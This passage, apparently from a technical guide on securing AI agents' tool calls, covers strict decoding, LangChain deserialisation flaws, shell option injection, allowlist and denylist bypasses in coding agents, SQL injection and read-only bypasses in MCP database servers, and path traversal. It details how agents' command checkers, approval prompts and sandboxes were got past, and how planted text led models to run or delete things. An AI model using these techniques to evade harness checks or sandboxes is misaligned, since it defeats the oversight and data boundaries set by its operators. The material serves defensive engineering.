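From here on, the checker, the approval dialog, the log and the wrapper all use `call`, a typed object with a single field. If the wrapper runs in another process, the harness serializes `call` to new JSON and never forwards `text`. The new JSON has only one `file` key, spelled one way, so parsers that keep the first value and parsers that keep the last read the same value.

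This also applies to security products that sit between the model and the tools. Lee and colleagues suggest intercepting calls there and checking them against a policy. Such a filter is another parser, and it is reliable only if it forwards its parsed version of the call.

Re-encoding the call as fresh JSON doesn't stop programs from interpreting its values differently. The number 9007199254740993 keeps its digits, but the next program may still round it. The decoder therefore has to limit whole numbers to the range that every program in the chain represents exactly, and it has to refuse null bytes. If any program will normalise text, the decoder should normalise it before the check, and nothing should normalise it afterwards.

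Strict decoding conflicts with Postel's Law, an old piece of engineering advice that programs should be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Sassaman and colleagues object that liberal parsers are inconsistent. Trail of Bits describes an attack that a liberal parser made possible in HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. An attacker could make an Amazon service reply to Vault in JSON instead of XML. Vault's XML parser skipped everything that didn't look like XML and read the attacker's identity from text that the attacker had placed inside the JSON.

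Models sometimes drop a bracket or add a comma. Here too, it is better for the harness to return an error than to guess the intended structure. Guessing saves a step but adds another interpretation of the text, while an error only requires a retry.

### Objects rebuilt from text

Many frameworks save objects as text, along with each object's class name, and later rebuild the objects from that text. If the agent can influence the text, it can choose which objects the program creates, a vulnerability called unsafe deserialisation.

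LangChain, a framework for building agents, marks its saved objects with a reserved key, `lc`. Its saving functions did not escape ordinary data that contained the same key, according to GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), so LangChain loaded that data as one of its own objects. This fails the earlier test that parse(unparse(*x*)) equals *x*. An attacker could use the flaw to extract secrets. The most common route, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373*, was through fields of the model's response, which LangChain saved and later reloaded. NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists the flaw as fixed in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. LangChain's JavaScript version had the same flaw.

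In May 2026, another advisory, OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), reported that some older LangChain functions loaded data with a far too broad list of permitted classes. An attacker could create any of LangChain's trusted objects, though not arbitrary Python ones, and choose their values. This let the attacker plant forged messages in a saved conversation, including messages that appeared to come from the system or the assistant. If a permitted class read credentials or opened a connection when an object was created, the attack might also expose credentials. The release that fixed this also closed a second gap, still open nearly five months after the first advisory, that had let an attacker's data avoid escaping.

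Escaping works only if it covers every marker that the loader recognises. Removing the markers is safer. Applications that reduced incoming data to a plain string or another fixed form before passing it to LangChain were unlikely to be exposed to the May flaw. The `read_note` decoder works this way. The harness's code sets the class to `ReadNote`, and the agent's text cannot change it.

### What a schema check proves

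With a single reading of the call in hand, the harness can check its form. A schema for `read_note` might be

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"file": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 60,
                         "pattern": "^[a-z0-9-]+\\.txt$"}},
 "required": ["file"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

A valid object has exactly one field, a string of at most 60 characters that matches the given pattern. The pattern permits no slashes, so `../project-8/budget.txt` fails. The last line forbids unknown fields, which JSON Schema, the notation used here, permits by default.

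The same schema can give different results depending on the software that applies it. In JavaScript's pattern language, `$` matches only at the end of the string. In Python's, it also matches just before a final line break, so `plan.txt` followed by a line break can pass in Python and fail in JavaScript. Range checks can also let bad values through. Python's JSON parser accepts the non-standard value `NaN` ("not a number"), and every comparison of size with `NaN` is false. A rule that rejects amounts above 100 therefore lets `NaN` through, while a rule that accepts only amounts between 0 and 100 rejects it.

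A schema check confirms the shape, type and range of the structure it examined. If the wrapper then goes back to the original text, what it finds there may not have the same properties. Sassaman and colleagues distinguish between whether an input is grammatical and whether it leads to a valid next state, and a schema check covers only the first. It can't establish whether `plan.txt` is a link to a file in another project, or whether note 12 belongs to project 7, because both depend on the state of the system.

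Checking a value's form also doesn't show how the next interpreter will read it. The text of a new note passed to `add_note` may contain the word "don't", and in SQL an apostrophe can end a quoted string. A pattern strict enough to exclude everything with a special meaning in SQL would reject ordinary English, so the wrapper has to accept the apostrophe and keep the database from treating it as syntax. Even the narrow pattern for file names allows `-plan.txt`, a legal file name that a command-line program may read as an option because it starts with a hyphen.

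## Running commands without turning arguments into code

How much an agent can do with a file name like `-plan.txt` depends on how the wrapper starts the program that receives it. The weakest design filters the agent's text and passes it to a shell, the program that interprets typed command lines. A somewhat safer design lets the agent write commands but runs only those whose names are on an approved list. A wrapper that always starts the same program and builds the arguments itself is safer still.

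### One search, with and without a shell

Suppose the agent for project 7 has a tool called `search_notes`. It takes one string, `text`, and runs a toy program called `seek`, which prints every line that contains the string. The simplest wrapper pastes the value into a command line:

```
seek {text} notes/
```

A shell splits this line into words and starts the program named by the first word. It also gives many characters a special meaning. A semicolon ends one command and begins another, so if `text` is `budget; cat ../project-8/budget.txt`, the shell runs a search and then prints project 8's budget.

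A filter that rejects only semicolons still lets through other shell syntax that can run commands. Line breaks, ampersands and vertical bars also separate commands, and `$(...)` runs a nested command and inserts its output. The filter's author has to know every such character in the shell that will read the line. Quoting works better because a Unix shell reads the whole value as one word if the wrapper puts it between single quotes and correctly escapes any quote inside it. Other shells have different quoting rules, so the wrapper has to follow those of the shell that will run the command.

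But the wrapper doesn't need a shell to start a program. It can pass the program an argument vector, which is a list of separate strings:

```
subprocess.run(["seek", text, "notes/"])
```

Now `seek` receives `budget; cat ../project-8/budget.txt` as a single string, searches the notes for it and finds nothing. The string can't start a second command, whatever characters it contains, because no shell parses it.

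`seek` still interprets its own arguments. Suppose it has an option `--via=PROGRAM`, which passes each file through another program before searching it, so that people can search compressed files. The agent saves a program called `convert` and then searches for `--via=./convert`. `seek` reads this as an option, takes `notes/` as the text to look for, and runs the agent's program on every file in the current directory. This is called option injection, and removing the shell does not prevent it.

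MITRE's *CWE-88*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, gives a similar example with a program that lists files. Its check on file names allowed only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, which rules out path traversal and shell injection. But a name that began with a hyphen was treated as an option, and the program listed the whole directory tree.

The parse-tree test from the first section doesn't detect this if it is applied only to the command line, because the value stays inside its own element of the list and `seek` then interprets that element. SonarSource's *Argument Injection Explained* reports that the flaw is common in code where somebody has already fixed a shell injection by quoting the value. In the talk *Wont you please please help me*, Chauchefoin (2023) counted only 163 published flaws of this class since 2004, compared with 21,085 flaws of all kinds in 2023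 up to that point. His team had found about 20 in two years, which suggests that the total is low partly because few people look for them.

### Where the double hyphen fails

The usual repair is to put a separator before the value:

```
subprocess.run(["seek", "--", text, "notes/"])
```

Under POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, the first `--` that isn't itself the value of an option marks the end of the options. Everything after it is an operand, plain data such as a search text or a file name. `seek` now searches for the characters `--via=./convert`. The separator is needed even when the value comes last, because the GNU tools found on most Linux systems accept options after operands by default, as the Linux Foundation's *Linux Standard Base Imaging Specification* points out.

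The `--` separator works only if the program recognises it. Some older programs, such as `zip`, have their own argument parsers that don't, and POSIX requires `echo` to treat `--` as ordinary text. For file names, SonarSource recommends adding `./` at the front. `./-plan.txt` refers to the same file as `-plan.txt` but doesn't start with a hyphen. This doesn't help with search text, because the prefix would change what the program looks for.

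In several commands of Git, the version-control program, `--` separates revisions (branch names and other version labels) from file names. A revision comes before the marker, so Git can still read it as an option. King explained this in a change to Git's documentation, which recommends a second marker, `--end-of-options`. Git introduced that marker in 2019, but two common subcommands rejected it until February 2024, according to *end of options* (2026), which examined how 19 package managers call Git. Seventeen of them run the Git program by default, and only one, Go's, uses `--end-of-options`. Go's developers put `--` before repository addresses in 2019, but had to add `--end-of-options` in January 2026 to fix a vulnerability. Composer, a package manager for PHP, also supports versions of Git that lack `--end-of-options`, so it rejects branch names that start with a hyphen.

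A separator also can't protect a value that belongs inside an option. Suppose the agent may choose how `seek` sorts its results, and the wrapper passes `--sort` followed by the agent's choice. `seek` interprets that choice by the rules for `--sort`, which might allow formulas or file names. If the wrapper drops empty values and the agent sends an empty choice, the vector becomes `["seek", "--sort", "--", text, "notes/"]`. `--sort` then takes the `--` as its value, so the separator is lost and `text` can be an option again. The wrapper can prevent both problems by accepting only `date` or `title` for the choice and refusing everything else.

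A wrapper can avoid the whole problem by calling a library instead of starting a program. Several libraries implement Git's main operations, and since they have no argument list, the agent has nowhere to insert an option. One of them, go-git, has had only one published flaw of this class, in the one part of its code that started the Git program. However, *end of options* notes that the library's maintainers have to keep up with Git's own security fixes.

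### Environment variables and configuration files

Besides its arguments, a program inherits environment variables, which are named pieces of text, from the process that started it, and many programs also read configuration files. Suppose `seek` takes default options from `.seekrc` in the directory where it starts, and the agent can write there. The agent saves `--via=./convert` in that file and then searches for "budget". The argument vector is what the developer intended, but `seek` still runs the agent's program.

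*ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study of eight coding agents, found real cases of both kinds. Some commands set an environment variable that made a permitted program write a trace file or load a different configuration. Git reads settings from the repository it is working on, and these settings can name programs for Git to run. In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex started in an untrusted repository, and its own status check called Git, which ran a program named in the repository's settings. This happened outside the sandbox and before the model's first turn, so no tool call was needed.

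A stricter wrapper for `search_notes` looks like this:

```
subprocess.run(
    ["/usr/bin/seek", "--no-config", "--", text, "/notes/project-7"],
    env={"LANG": "C.UTF-8"}, cwd="/")
```

The full path prevents the system from finding another program called `seek` in a directory the agent can write to. The `env` argument replaces the inherited environment, so `seek` also doesn't receive any credentials stored there. If a program has no option like `--no-config`, its configuration files have to be somewhere the agent can't change them.

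### Permitting commands by name

A coding agent may need dozens of programs, and writing a careful wrapper for each one takes time. Many harnesses therefore offer one general command tool and use an allowlist of command names to decide which commands may run without a person's approval.

In October 2025, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* described how the company's researchers bypassed such approval in three popular agents, using a single prompt each time. (RCE stands for remote code execution, running code of the attacker's choice on someone else's machine.) The company withheld the products' names because disclosure was still under way.

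- One agent permitted a broad set of commands, including a program that runs a project's tests, and didn't check their options. The test program has an option to run the tests through another program.
- Another agent had a shorter list, blocked well-known options that start programs, and asked a person before creating files. Its filter overlooked two permitted commands. The researchers used one to write a file and the other to execute it.
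- The last agent had a separate wrapper for each program, which Trail of Bits calls a facade. The wrapper validated the agent's text but then added it to the argument vector without a separator, as in the first version of `search_notes`.

The first two designs relied on a command's name determining what it can do. The facade relied on programs not reading a supplied value as an option, and adding a separator before the value ensures this. An allowlist of names is harder to fix, because someone has to work out what every option of every listed program does.

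Trail of Bits ranks sandboxing as the most effective defence, facades next, and allowlists of "safe" commands last. It considers allowlists "fundamentally flawed" without a sandbox. The ranking is based on audit experience rather than a controlled comparison, but Li's measurements support ranking allowlists low.

Li ran each agent's own checker on a command, executed the same command in Bash inside an isolated container, and recorded which programs started and which files changed. One set of 55 commands used only programs from an allowlist of supposedly read-only programs, yet every command wrote a file or started another program. The eight checkers allowed between 9 and 47 of them. Six allowed a command that used `uniq`, which removes repeated lines and writes its output to the second file named. That command contains no options, so a double hyphen wouldn't have stopped it. Mistral Vibe's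 developers had written special checks for 15 programs, but the agent still allowed 20 of the 55 commands.

Denylists have a worse problem, because whoever writes one must think of every command that could do the harm. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, collected 1,709 denylists for agents from GitHub. They had a language model infer which file operations each list was meant to block and suggest other commands with the same effect. They then ran those commands in a sandbox to confirm that they worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists missed at least one such command. One project had blocked six commands that could print its secret settings, but not the ordinary command for copying files, which can copy a file to the screen. On average, a list would have needed 217 more commands to be complete.

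Lists written by professionals also have gaps. In its automatic mode, Anthropic's Claude Code uses a built-in list to identify commands that can run arbitrary code, then sends them to a second model for review. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard text-processing language that can start a shell.

Chen and Lin may be judging these lists by a standard they weren't meant to meet. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe rules that match forbidden command text as guardrails against accidents, and a list that blocks the six most obvious commands prevents many accidents. But an adversarial agent can use a command that isn't on the list. Asking a person to approve every command the list doesn't block may not stop it either, because users approve 93% of such requests, according to figures that Chen and Lin cite.

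An allowlist can also weaken a sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the company's rules let common benign commands run without approval outside the sandbox. When Li tested the 55 commands, Codex's read-only sandbox by itself prevented lasting changes to files in every case. Once Li added rules that allowed the inspection programs, 39 of the 55 matched a rule, and a match switched the sandbox off even though the user had asked for read-only mode throughout. A harness can avoid this by ensuring that approving a command never changes its sandbox.

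### Reading a command line before approving it

If the agent writes a line for a real shell, the checker must first work out which commands the line contains. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes a simple method in which the checker splits the line into segments, takes the first word of each and ignores keywords such as `if`. This gives the correct names only if the shell would split the line in the same places. The duplicate keys in the previous section were a small case of this problem, and shell syntax is far more complicated than JSON.

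Shells also rewrite a line before they run it. They replace variables with their values, wildcards with matching file names and nested commands with their output. The line `$TOOL notes/` doesn't contain the name of the program it runs. A checker has to predict the result of every expansion or refuse lines that require one.

The developers of the agent OpenClaw fixed three faults of this sort within days in February 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces all three to the assumption that a program can determine what a command will do by splitting its text into pieces. In one case, a line break followed a backslash inside double quotes. The shell deletes both characters and joins the text on either side, which here formed a nested command. The checker failed to detect the nested command because it treated the two characters as an ordinary escape.

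A checker can still make such errors when it uses the shell's own parser. *Bad Vibes*, a talk by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman at Black Hat Asia 2026, showed this for Google's Gemini CLI and its checks on commands for PowerShell, a Windows shell. At first, a bug made the agent always start an older Windows shell and check only the beginning of the line, so any command could follow a permitted one. After a fix, the agent used PowerShell's parser to build a syntax tree, collected all the "command" nodes and looked up their names in the allowlist. This caught a second command after a semicolon.

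But PowerShell is also a full programming language built on Microsoft's .NET platform. A line can call .NET methods, which are not "command" nodes, and such a call can turn text into code and run it. The checker found one permitted command and approved the line. The parser had built the tree correctly, but the checker was designed as if only command nodes could perform actions. A checker can avoid this mistake by rejecting any line that contains a kind of node it isn't designed to check.

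According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex splits a shell script into separate commands only when the script consists of plain words joined by simple operators, with no variables or wildcards. This follows the advice to choose the weakest input language that is sufficient. On Li's test of unusual syntax, Codex allowed 3.0% of the harmful commands, while the most permissive checker allowed 55.8%.

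Li's own fix, ShellPlan, removes the second reading. It translates a limited part of Bash into a structured plan, checks the plan, and then starts the programs itself with argument vectors. For 20 common programs, it also specifies which options and how many operands are acceptable. An earlier version without those specifications still allowed 32 of the 55 commands described above. The finished version allowed none of 4,174 harmful test cases.

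ShellPlan also stops some legitimate work. In a trial with ten models and nobody to approve exceptions, agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan and 93 without any checker. The six strongest models lost little, completing 56 of their 60 tasks, while the four smaller ones fell from 33 of 40 to 18. In real recordings from an agent called OpenHands, ShellPlan approved none of 108 read-only steps because each began by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. These results come from a preprint whose only author designed the system. Two rounds of auditing found 33 faults in earlier versions, including 14 that affected security, which shows how hard such a checker is to get right even when its author knows the problem well.

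### The other findings in *Bad Vibes*

The PowerShell case was one of many. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, divide an attack on a coding agent into three steps, which are reaching the model, getting past its safeguards and causing harm on the machine. They focus on the last step, so they assume that the attacker can already make the agent request any tool call. For agents with a sandbox, they assume that the attacker can run any code inside it and still use the agent's other tools outside it. This is nearly the same as assuming that the agent itself is adversarial.

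They reported faults in products from most of the major vendors. The table gives their totals and the number of products in each of their lists. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Some of the CVEs counted here were reserved but not yet public.

| Kind of fault | Reports | Products | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| File system | 43 | 15 | 9 |
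| Sandbox escape | 13 | 5 | 1 |

The rows for file-system faults, which include alternative spellings of protected file names, add up to 42, not 43. With 42, the three kinds total 81. This matches the closing slide, where the researchers say they had made more than 81 reports before they stopped counting. That slide also gives 18 CVEs, but the lists contain 17. Black Hat's *Bad Vibes* (2026), the published summary of the talk, gives "70+".

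Small discrepancies like these don't matter much, but the counts need some care because they are counts of reports, and vendors didn't accept all of them as serious. The researchers also don't say how many attempts failed, so the numbers can't show which product is safest. A product with many reports may have received more attention. The more useful finding is that each type of fault appeared in many agents, whose developers had apparently made the same assumptions independently.

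Some vendors didn't consider it a severe problem that planted text could make an agent start programs. Most large vendors fixed faults quickly but were slow to assign CVEs, so the number of CVEs is a poor guide to how many flaws a product has had. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor together paid about $50,000 in rewards. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman say some vendors, mostly larger ones, try hard to provide both security and autonomy, while others leave users to choose between the two. They advise users to run these agents in a container or a virtual machine.

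They also found that most of the command and file faults allowed sandbox escapes. The sandbox usually covers only the tool that runs commands, while permitted commands and the file tools run outside it.

### When the tool is a shell

Everything so far assumes that somebody can state which commands the agent should be able to run. If the tool is a general shell, its argument is already a program, so there is nothing to inject into. A perfect parser would identify the commands the agent had requested, but the agent would be permitted to run all of them.

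A tool can act as a general shell without looking like one. Suppose an allowlist contains only a text editor and a command that runs the project's tests. The agent can write a test that reads project 8's budget and then run the tests, without using a forbidden name, an unusual option or odd syntax. Build tools, package managers and language interpreters give it the same freedom, so an allowlist that includes any one of them lets the agent run anything.

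ShellPlan's guarantees have the same limit. Li's proof that approved commands write only to permitted files covers programs with a detailed specification, but explicitly excludes test runners and package managers because they execute the project's code. When Li permitted a test program in recordings of real coding work, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan approved had effects that the read-only reference policy prohibited, and all 44 were runs of the test program.

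Inspecting the code first can't close this gap. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether running it will open a particular file. A cautious checker could reject any program it couldn't analyse, but it would then reject much of the ordinary code that a coding agent is meant to write. A check on the tool call also can't affect the program once it has started.

If the agent's job needs only a few operations, the developer can provide them through narrow wrappers instead of a shell. If the job requires running arbitrary code, the bound *B* on the tool's effects is whatever the sandbox permits, and the command list can't make it smaller. The list can still prevent accidents and reduce how often the harness interrupts a person, provided that a match never gives the command more access than the sandbox would.

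## Passing values to a database

With a general shell, the developer has nothing to check. A database is easier to protect because the wrapper can send the query and its values separately, much as an argument vector separates search text from the program name. This works as long as the agent supplies only values. If a tool accepts a complete SQL query, as many do, the database engine has to enforce the limits.

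### The query first, the values afterwards

`list_notes` pasted the year into its query, so `2024 OR 1=1` became part of the program. A better wrapper puts a placeholder where the value belongs:

```
query = "SELECT title FROM notes WHERE project = 7 AND year = $1"
rows = db.fetch(query, year)
```

This is a prepared statement. The engine handles it in three steps:

1. It parses the text, placeholder included, into a tree. The tree has an AND at the top, with the project comparison on one side and the year comparison on the other. The placeholder is a single leaf.
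2. It looks up the table and columns and works out what type the missing value must have.
3. It receives the value, converts it to that type, stores it in the leaf and runs the query.

The database parses the query before it receives the bound value, and it never parses the value as SQL. The parse tree therefore has the same shape whatever the value is. Under Su and Wassermann's definition, an input is an injection only if it doesn't exactly fill a permitted node in the tree, and a bound value always fills its one leaf. If `year` is a number column, `2024 OR 1=1` fails the conversion. If it is a text column, the engine looks for notes whose year is that exact string and finds none.

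The argument holds only if the engine itself does the binding. Some client libraries imitate prepared statements by escaping the value and pasting it into the query text, which the engine then parses. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on controlling the data that agents handle, considers escaping sufficient for SQL, and it is if the escaping follows the rules of the engine that reads the result. In *Inside PostHog*, Willison (2025) summarises an attack on an analytics platform in which faulty escaping by the ClickHouse database helped a researcher run code on another database.

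### What a placeholder can't hold

A placeholder can't stand for a table name, a column name or a sort direction, because the engine needs these to build the query. If the wrapper writes `ORDER BY $1` and binds the word `title`, the engine sorts every row by the same piece of text, which leaves the order unchanged. Developers who run into this often go back to pasting. A safer way is to let the agent choose from fixed fragments:

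```
ORDERS = {"newest": "year DESC", "title": "title ASC"}
query = "SELECT title FROM notes WHERE project = 7 ORDER BY " + ORDERS[sort]
```

The agent's text selects a fragment but never enters the query, and an unknown choice raises an error.

The security company Akamai found this gap in the MCP server for Apache Doris, an analytics database. One of its tools took a query and a database name as separate arguments. The server validated the query but put the unchecked name in front of it, so an attacker could write whole statements into the name. Apache issued a patch in December 2025.

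Wildcards also keep their meaning inside a bound value. Suppose `find_note` looks for titles with `title LIKE $1`, and the developer assumes that an agent must know a note's title to find it. In a `LIKE` comparison, `%` matches any text, so an agent that sends `%` gets every title in the project, even though the query's parse tree hasn't changed. The wrapper can escape the wildcards, or use `=` if it needs an exact match.

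A value that was stored safely can still cause an injection when a later query uses it. `add_note` binds a new title, so the database stores it exactly, including any apostrophes. If a nightly report then reads the titles back and pastes them into another query, the database may run part of a title as SQL. The report's author assumed that text from the company's own database was safe. An adversarial agent can store a malicious title and wait for the report to run, so every query that uses the value has to bind it.

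### When the argument is the whole query

Suppose the agent also has `query_notes`, whose only argument is `sql`. Such tools are popular because, as *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* points out, predefined queries require developers to predict all the data future tasks will need. But the agent now controls the query's entire parse tree. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into SQL, still lists parameterised queries among its countermeasures to malicious queries. They can help a well-behaved model keep a customer's name from being run as code, but they don't restrict a model that deliberately writes a harmful query.

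*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this design, tested a chatbot on a job-listing website built for the experiment. GPT-3.5 wrote the queries, and the database login had full permissions. The researchers instructed the model only to read data. It refused a plain request to delete a table, but complied in all 30 runs when the message included a fake record of the same request succeeding. Another instruction, to return only the current user's data, failed when the attacker claimed to be someone else.

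Newer models resist such tricks much better, so those success rates are out of date. The two most useful defences didn't depend on the model. A read-only database login stopped the attacks that changed records. To limit what could be read, Pedro and colleagues rewrote each query to replace the sensitive table with a subquery containing only the current user's rows. The rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average. Neither defence stopped a planted job posting from making the model say there were no jobs, since that attack only required the model to read the posting.

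*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) extends the idea to other interpreters, such as template engines and XML parsers.

Anthropic's sample SQLite server for MCP shows how easily the two kinds of tool get confused. It passed the agent's query text straight to the database, which Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes as a classic SQL injection. In its example, a customer's support ticket contains SQL that adds a second ticket with instructions for an agent, which later reads them and emails customer data to the attacker. The proposed fix accepts values separately from the query and refuses any query that contains a semicolon. This helps an honest agent copy a ticket safely, but a hostile agent can still write the second ticket itself, or delete a table, in a single statement.

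Trend Micro reported the flaw in June 2025. Anthropic replied that the server was an archived demonstration and out of scope, and no patch was planned. Developers had copied the repository more than 5,000 times, though that doesn't show how many of them ran this server.

### Why a read-only transaction is weaker than a read-only role

Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, another database, did include a restriction on the agent. It ran the agent's SQL from each call in a read-only transaction, which blocks changes to tables, and then rolled the transaction back. But Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reported that the client library accepted several statements in one string, so the agent's SQL could close the transaction and run further statements outside it with all the rights of the login.

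The read-only mode was a session setting, and SQL statements can change the settings of the session they run in. A role is a database identity with its own permissions. If a role's only permission is to read certain tables, statements run under that role cannot add another permission, because granting permissions requires a right that the role lacks.

A restricted role doesn't protect the session, though. The server reused its connections, and Datadog Security Labs showed that one call could set the query time limit to a millisecond, making later calls on that connection fail, even those from other users. The fix was to close the connection after every call and send the agent's text as a prepared statement. This prepared statement has no values to bind and only stops the agent from adding a second statement, since PostgreSQL accepts just one in each.

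Anthropic fixed the server's source code in May 2025, six months after the first report, and archived it the same day. Anthropic didn't publish the fix to the package registry, where the vulnerable version still had about 21,000 downloads a week in August.

### Servers that inspect the query

Other tool servers check whether the agent's SQL is harmless. This approach failed for shell commands, and it has failed for SQL in the same ways.

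The simplest check on a query looks at its first word. The MCP tool in ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, accepted a query if it began with a permitted word such as `SELECT` and contained nothing from a denylist. It then sent the whole text over a connection that allowed several statements. In *CVE-2026-48774*, Sawicki sent a harmless query followed by a command to rename a table. The table was renamed, but the tool returned only the first result, so its reply looked normal. ProxySQL fixed this in version 4.0.9. OSV's *CVE 2025 59333* describes the same combination of a first-word check and a multi-statement connection in an earlier server. Limiting each call to one statement doesn't make the first-word check safe, because PostgreSQL allows a single statement that begins with `WITH` and deletes rows.

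The denylist in the PostgreSQL server from Amazon's AWS Labs had two gaps. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) says that crafted SQL could change data despite the read-only restriction. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, the list omitted a function that changes session settings from inside an ordinary `SELECT`. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed that the default read-only mode allowed an export statement that can send its output to a program on the database host. This worked only on self-managed databases where the login had administrator rights or permission to start programs. Version 1.1.7 fixed both gaps. Langroid, a framework for building agents, searched the query for the names of functions that read files, but SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54760* reports that its search pattern missed other spellings of the same call.

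A real SQL parser solves the spelling problem, but the check that uses it can still have gaps. Postgres MCP Pro checks the parse tree against a list of permitted functions. *MCP database servers' "read-only mode" is a string check*, a February 2026 review of several servers' source code, called it the only one with the correct architecture. But VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* reports that the server never checked functions in the part of a query that names its tables, so an attacker could use one there to read files on the database host. The parser built the correct tree, but the checker missed one kind of node, as also happened with Gemini CLI and PowerShell.

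Several servers have flaws like these. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) reports that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 servers, including the official one for MariaDB. Vivek's company sells a hosted alternative, but the three causes he lists match the cases above: incomplete denylists, several statements in one call, and arguments pasted into SQL. In both bulletins, AWS calls a role with minimal privileges the strongest control, because the database then enforces the boundary "regardless of what SQL reaches it". A text check can still give a clearer error message to an agent that isn't attacking.

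### Limits that the engine enforces

For `query_notes`, the database administrator could set up a role and a view, which is a stored query that other queries can treat as a table. In PostgreSQL:

```
CREATE ROLE agent_7 LOGIN CONNECTION LIMIT 2;
CREATE VIEW notes_7 WITH (security_barrier) AS
    SELECT title, year, body FROM notes WHERE project = 7;
GRANT SELECT ON notes_7 TO agent_7;
```

The role can read the view but not the table behind it, so the agent sees only project 7's notes whatever query it writes. The engine does the same job as the rewriting program of Pedro and colleagues, but without a second SQL parser that could interpret a query differently from the first.

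The `security_barrier` option prevents hidden rows from leaking through error messages. Without it, the engine may test the agent's conditions before the view's. A condition that converts each title to a number would then fail on a title from project 8, and the harness would return an error message quoting that title to the model.

The bound also depends on permissions set elsewhere. PostgreSQL gives every role any privileges granted to everyone. A stored function can also run with its owner's rights instead of the caller's, which makes it a deputy in Hardy's sense. The administrator has to check these grants and functions before relying on the view.

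With hundreds of projects, row-level security is more convenient than hundreds of views. The administrator attaches a rule to the table, and the engine applies it to every query. To apply the rule, the engine needs the agent's project. Vivek recommends that the server get the project from the authenticated user and store it as a setting for the current transaction. This works for a tool that takes only values, but an agent that writes its own SQL can change the setting, so for `query_notes` the rule should depend on the login.

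PostgreSQL's administrators and some powerful application roles bypass row-level security. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a coding agent read messages from customers while connected to the Supabase database service with such a role. Instructions planted in one message could lead the agent to data that row-level security was supposed to protect.

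Developers can also avoid raw SQL without writing a tool for every question. Microsoft (2026) describes an MCP server that exposes only the tables, views and stored procedures listed in its configuration, and limits the operations and fields available to each role.

### A valid query that exhausts the server

Permission to read is also permission to make the engine work. Suppose the agent can read three tables of 10,000 rows each and sends

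```
SELECT count(*) FROM notes_7, authors, tags
```

The query has no condition for matching rows, so the engine combines every row with every other. That gives 10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000 = 10¹² combinations. At ten million combinations a second, the query would run for more than a day. An agent that intends no harm can write such a query by forgetting a condition.

A limit on returned rows wouldn't stop this query, because its result is a single number. *AgentNLQ* (2026), a system that answers questions by writing SQL, combines configurable row limits with a list of blocked statement types such as `insert` and `drop`, and this query would pass both checks.

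A time limit stops a query that runs too long. The agent may be able to change the limit for its own session, but PostgreSQL starts timing when a statement begins, so a change made within that statement doesn't affect it. If every call gets one statement and a new connection, the next call starts with the original limit. Large sorts can also fill the disk with temporary files, but PostgreSQL has a cap on these that ordinary roles can't raise.

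An agent can still resend a query each time the engine cancels it. `CONNECTION LIMIT 2` keeps the agent from running more than two queries at once, and if it queries a separate copy of the database, those two won't slow down anyone else's work.

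## Keeping file operations inside one directory

A database role limits what the agent can read, whatever query it writes, but file tools often have no such limit. If the wrapper for `read_note` runs as a user who can open every project's files, the wrapper has to determine from a file name whether the file belongs to project 7. The schema in the decoding section avoided this problem by rejecting every slash. But real projects have subdirectories, and an agent that works in them needs names like `meetings/may.txt`. Once the schema permits slashes, the wrapper needs another way to keep the agent inside `/notes/project-7`.

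### Checks on the text of a path

Rejecting names with a `..` segment, which stands for the parent directory, is not enough to keep an agent inside `/notes/project-7`. The agent can still send an absolute path such as `/notes/project-8/budget.txt`. Python's `os.path.join` discards the first path when the second is absolute, so a wrapper that joins `/notes/project-7` with this path opens project 8's budget.

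On Unix, the wrapper can also refuse names that start with a slash, but Windows has more cases to handle. In *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, an article on Go's file functions, Neil (2025) points out that Windows doesn't count `\foo` as absolute, because it is relative to the current drive, and that names such as `COM1` refer to devices instead of files. Go's `filepath.IsLocal` function handles these cases, and a library function like this is safer than a list of bad patterns written from memory.

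Refusing every `..` also rejects harmless names such as `drafts/../plan.txt`. Many wrappers therefore normalise the path, which means simplifying its text, and then test how the result begins:

```
path = os.path.normpath(os.path.join("/notes/project-7", name))
if not path.startswith("/notes/project-7"):
    raise PermissionError(name)
```

Checking that a resolved path starts with `/notes/project-7` blocks `../project-8/budget.txt` but allows `../project-70/budget.txt`. The check compares characters rather than whole directory names, and `/notes/project-70` starts with the same characters. Adding a slash to the end of the permitted prefix fixes this.

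Anthropic's reference file-system server for MCP had this flaw, now known as CVE-2025-53110. The server takes a list of permitted directories at start-up and should refuse access to everything else. *EscapeRoute*, by Beber of the security company Cymulate, showed that an agent could list, read and write in any directory whose path began with a permitted one. *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes the same flaw, found independently. In its example, a user who shares `/mnt/finance/data` also shares `/mnt/finance/data-archived`, so an agent could reach the wrong files without anyone planning an attack.

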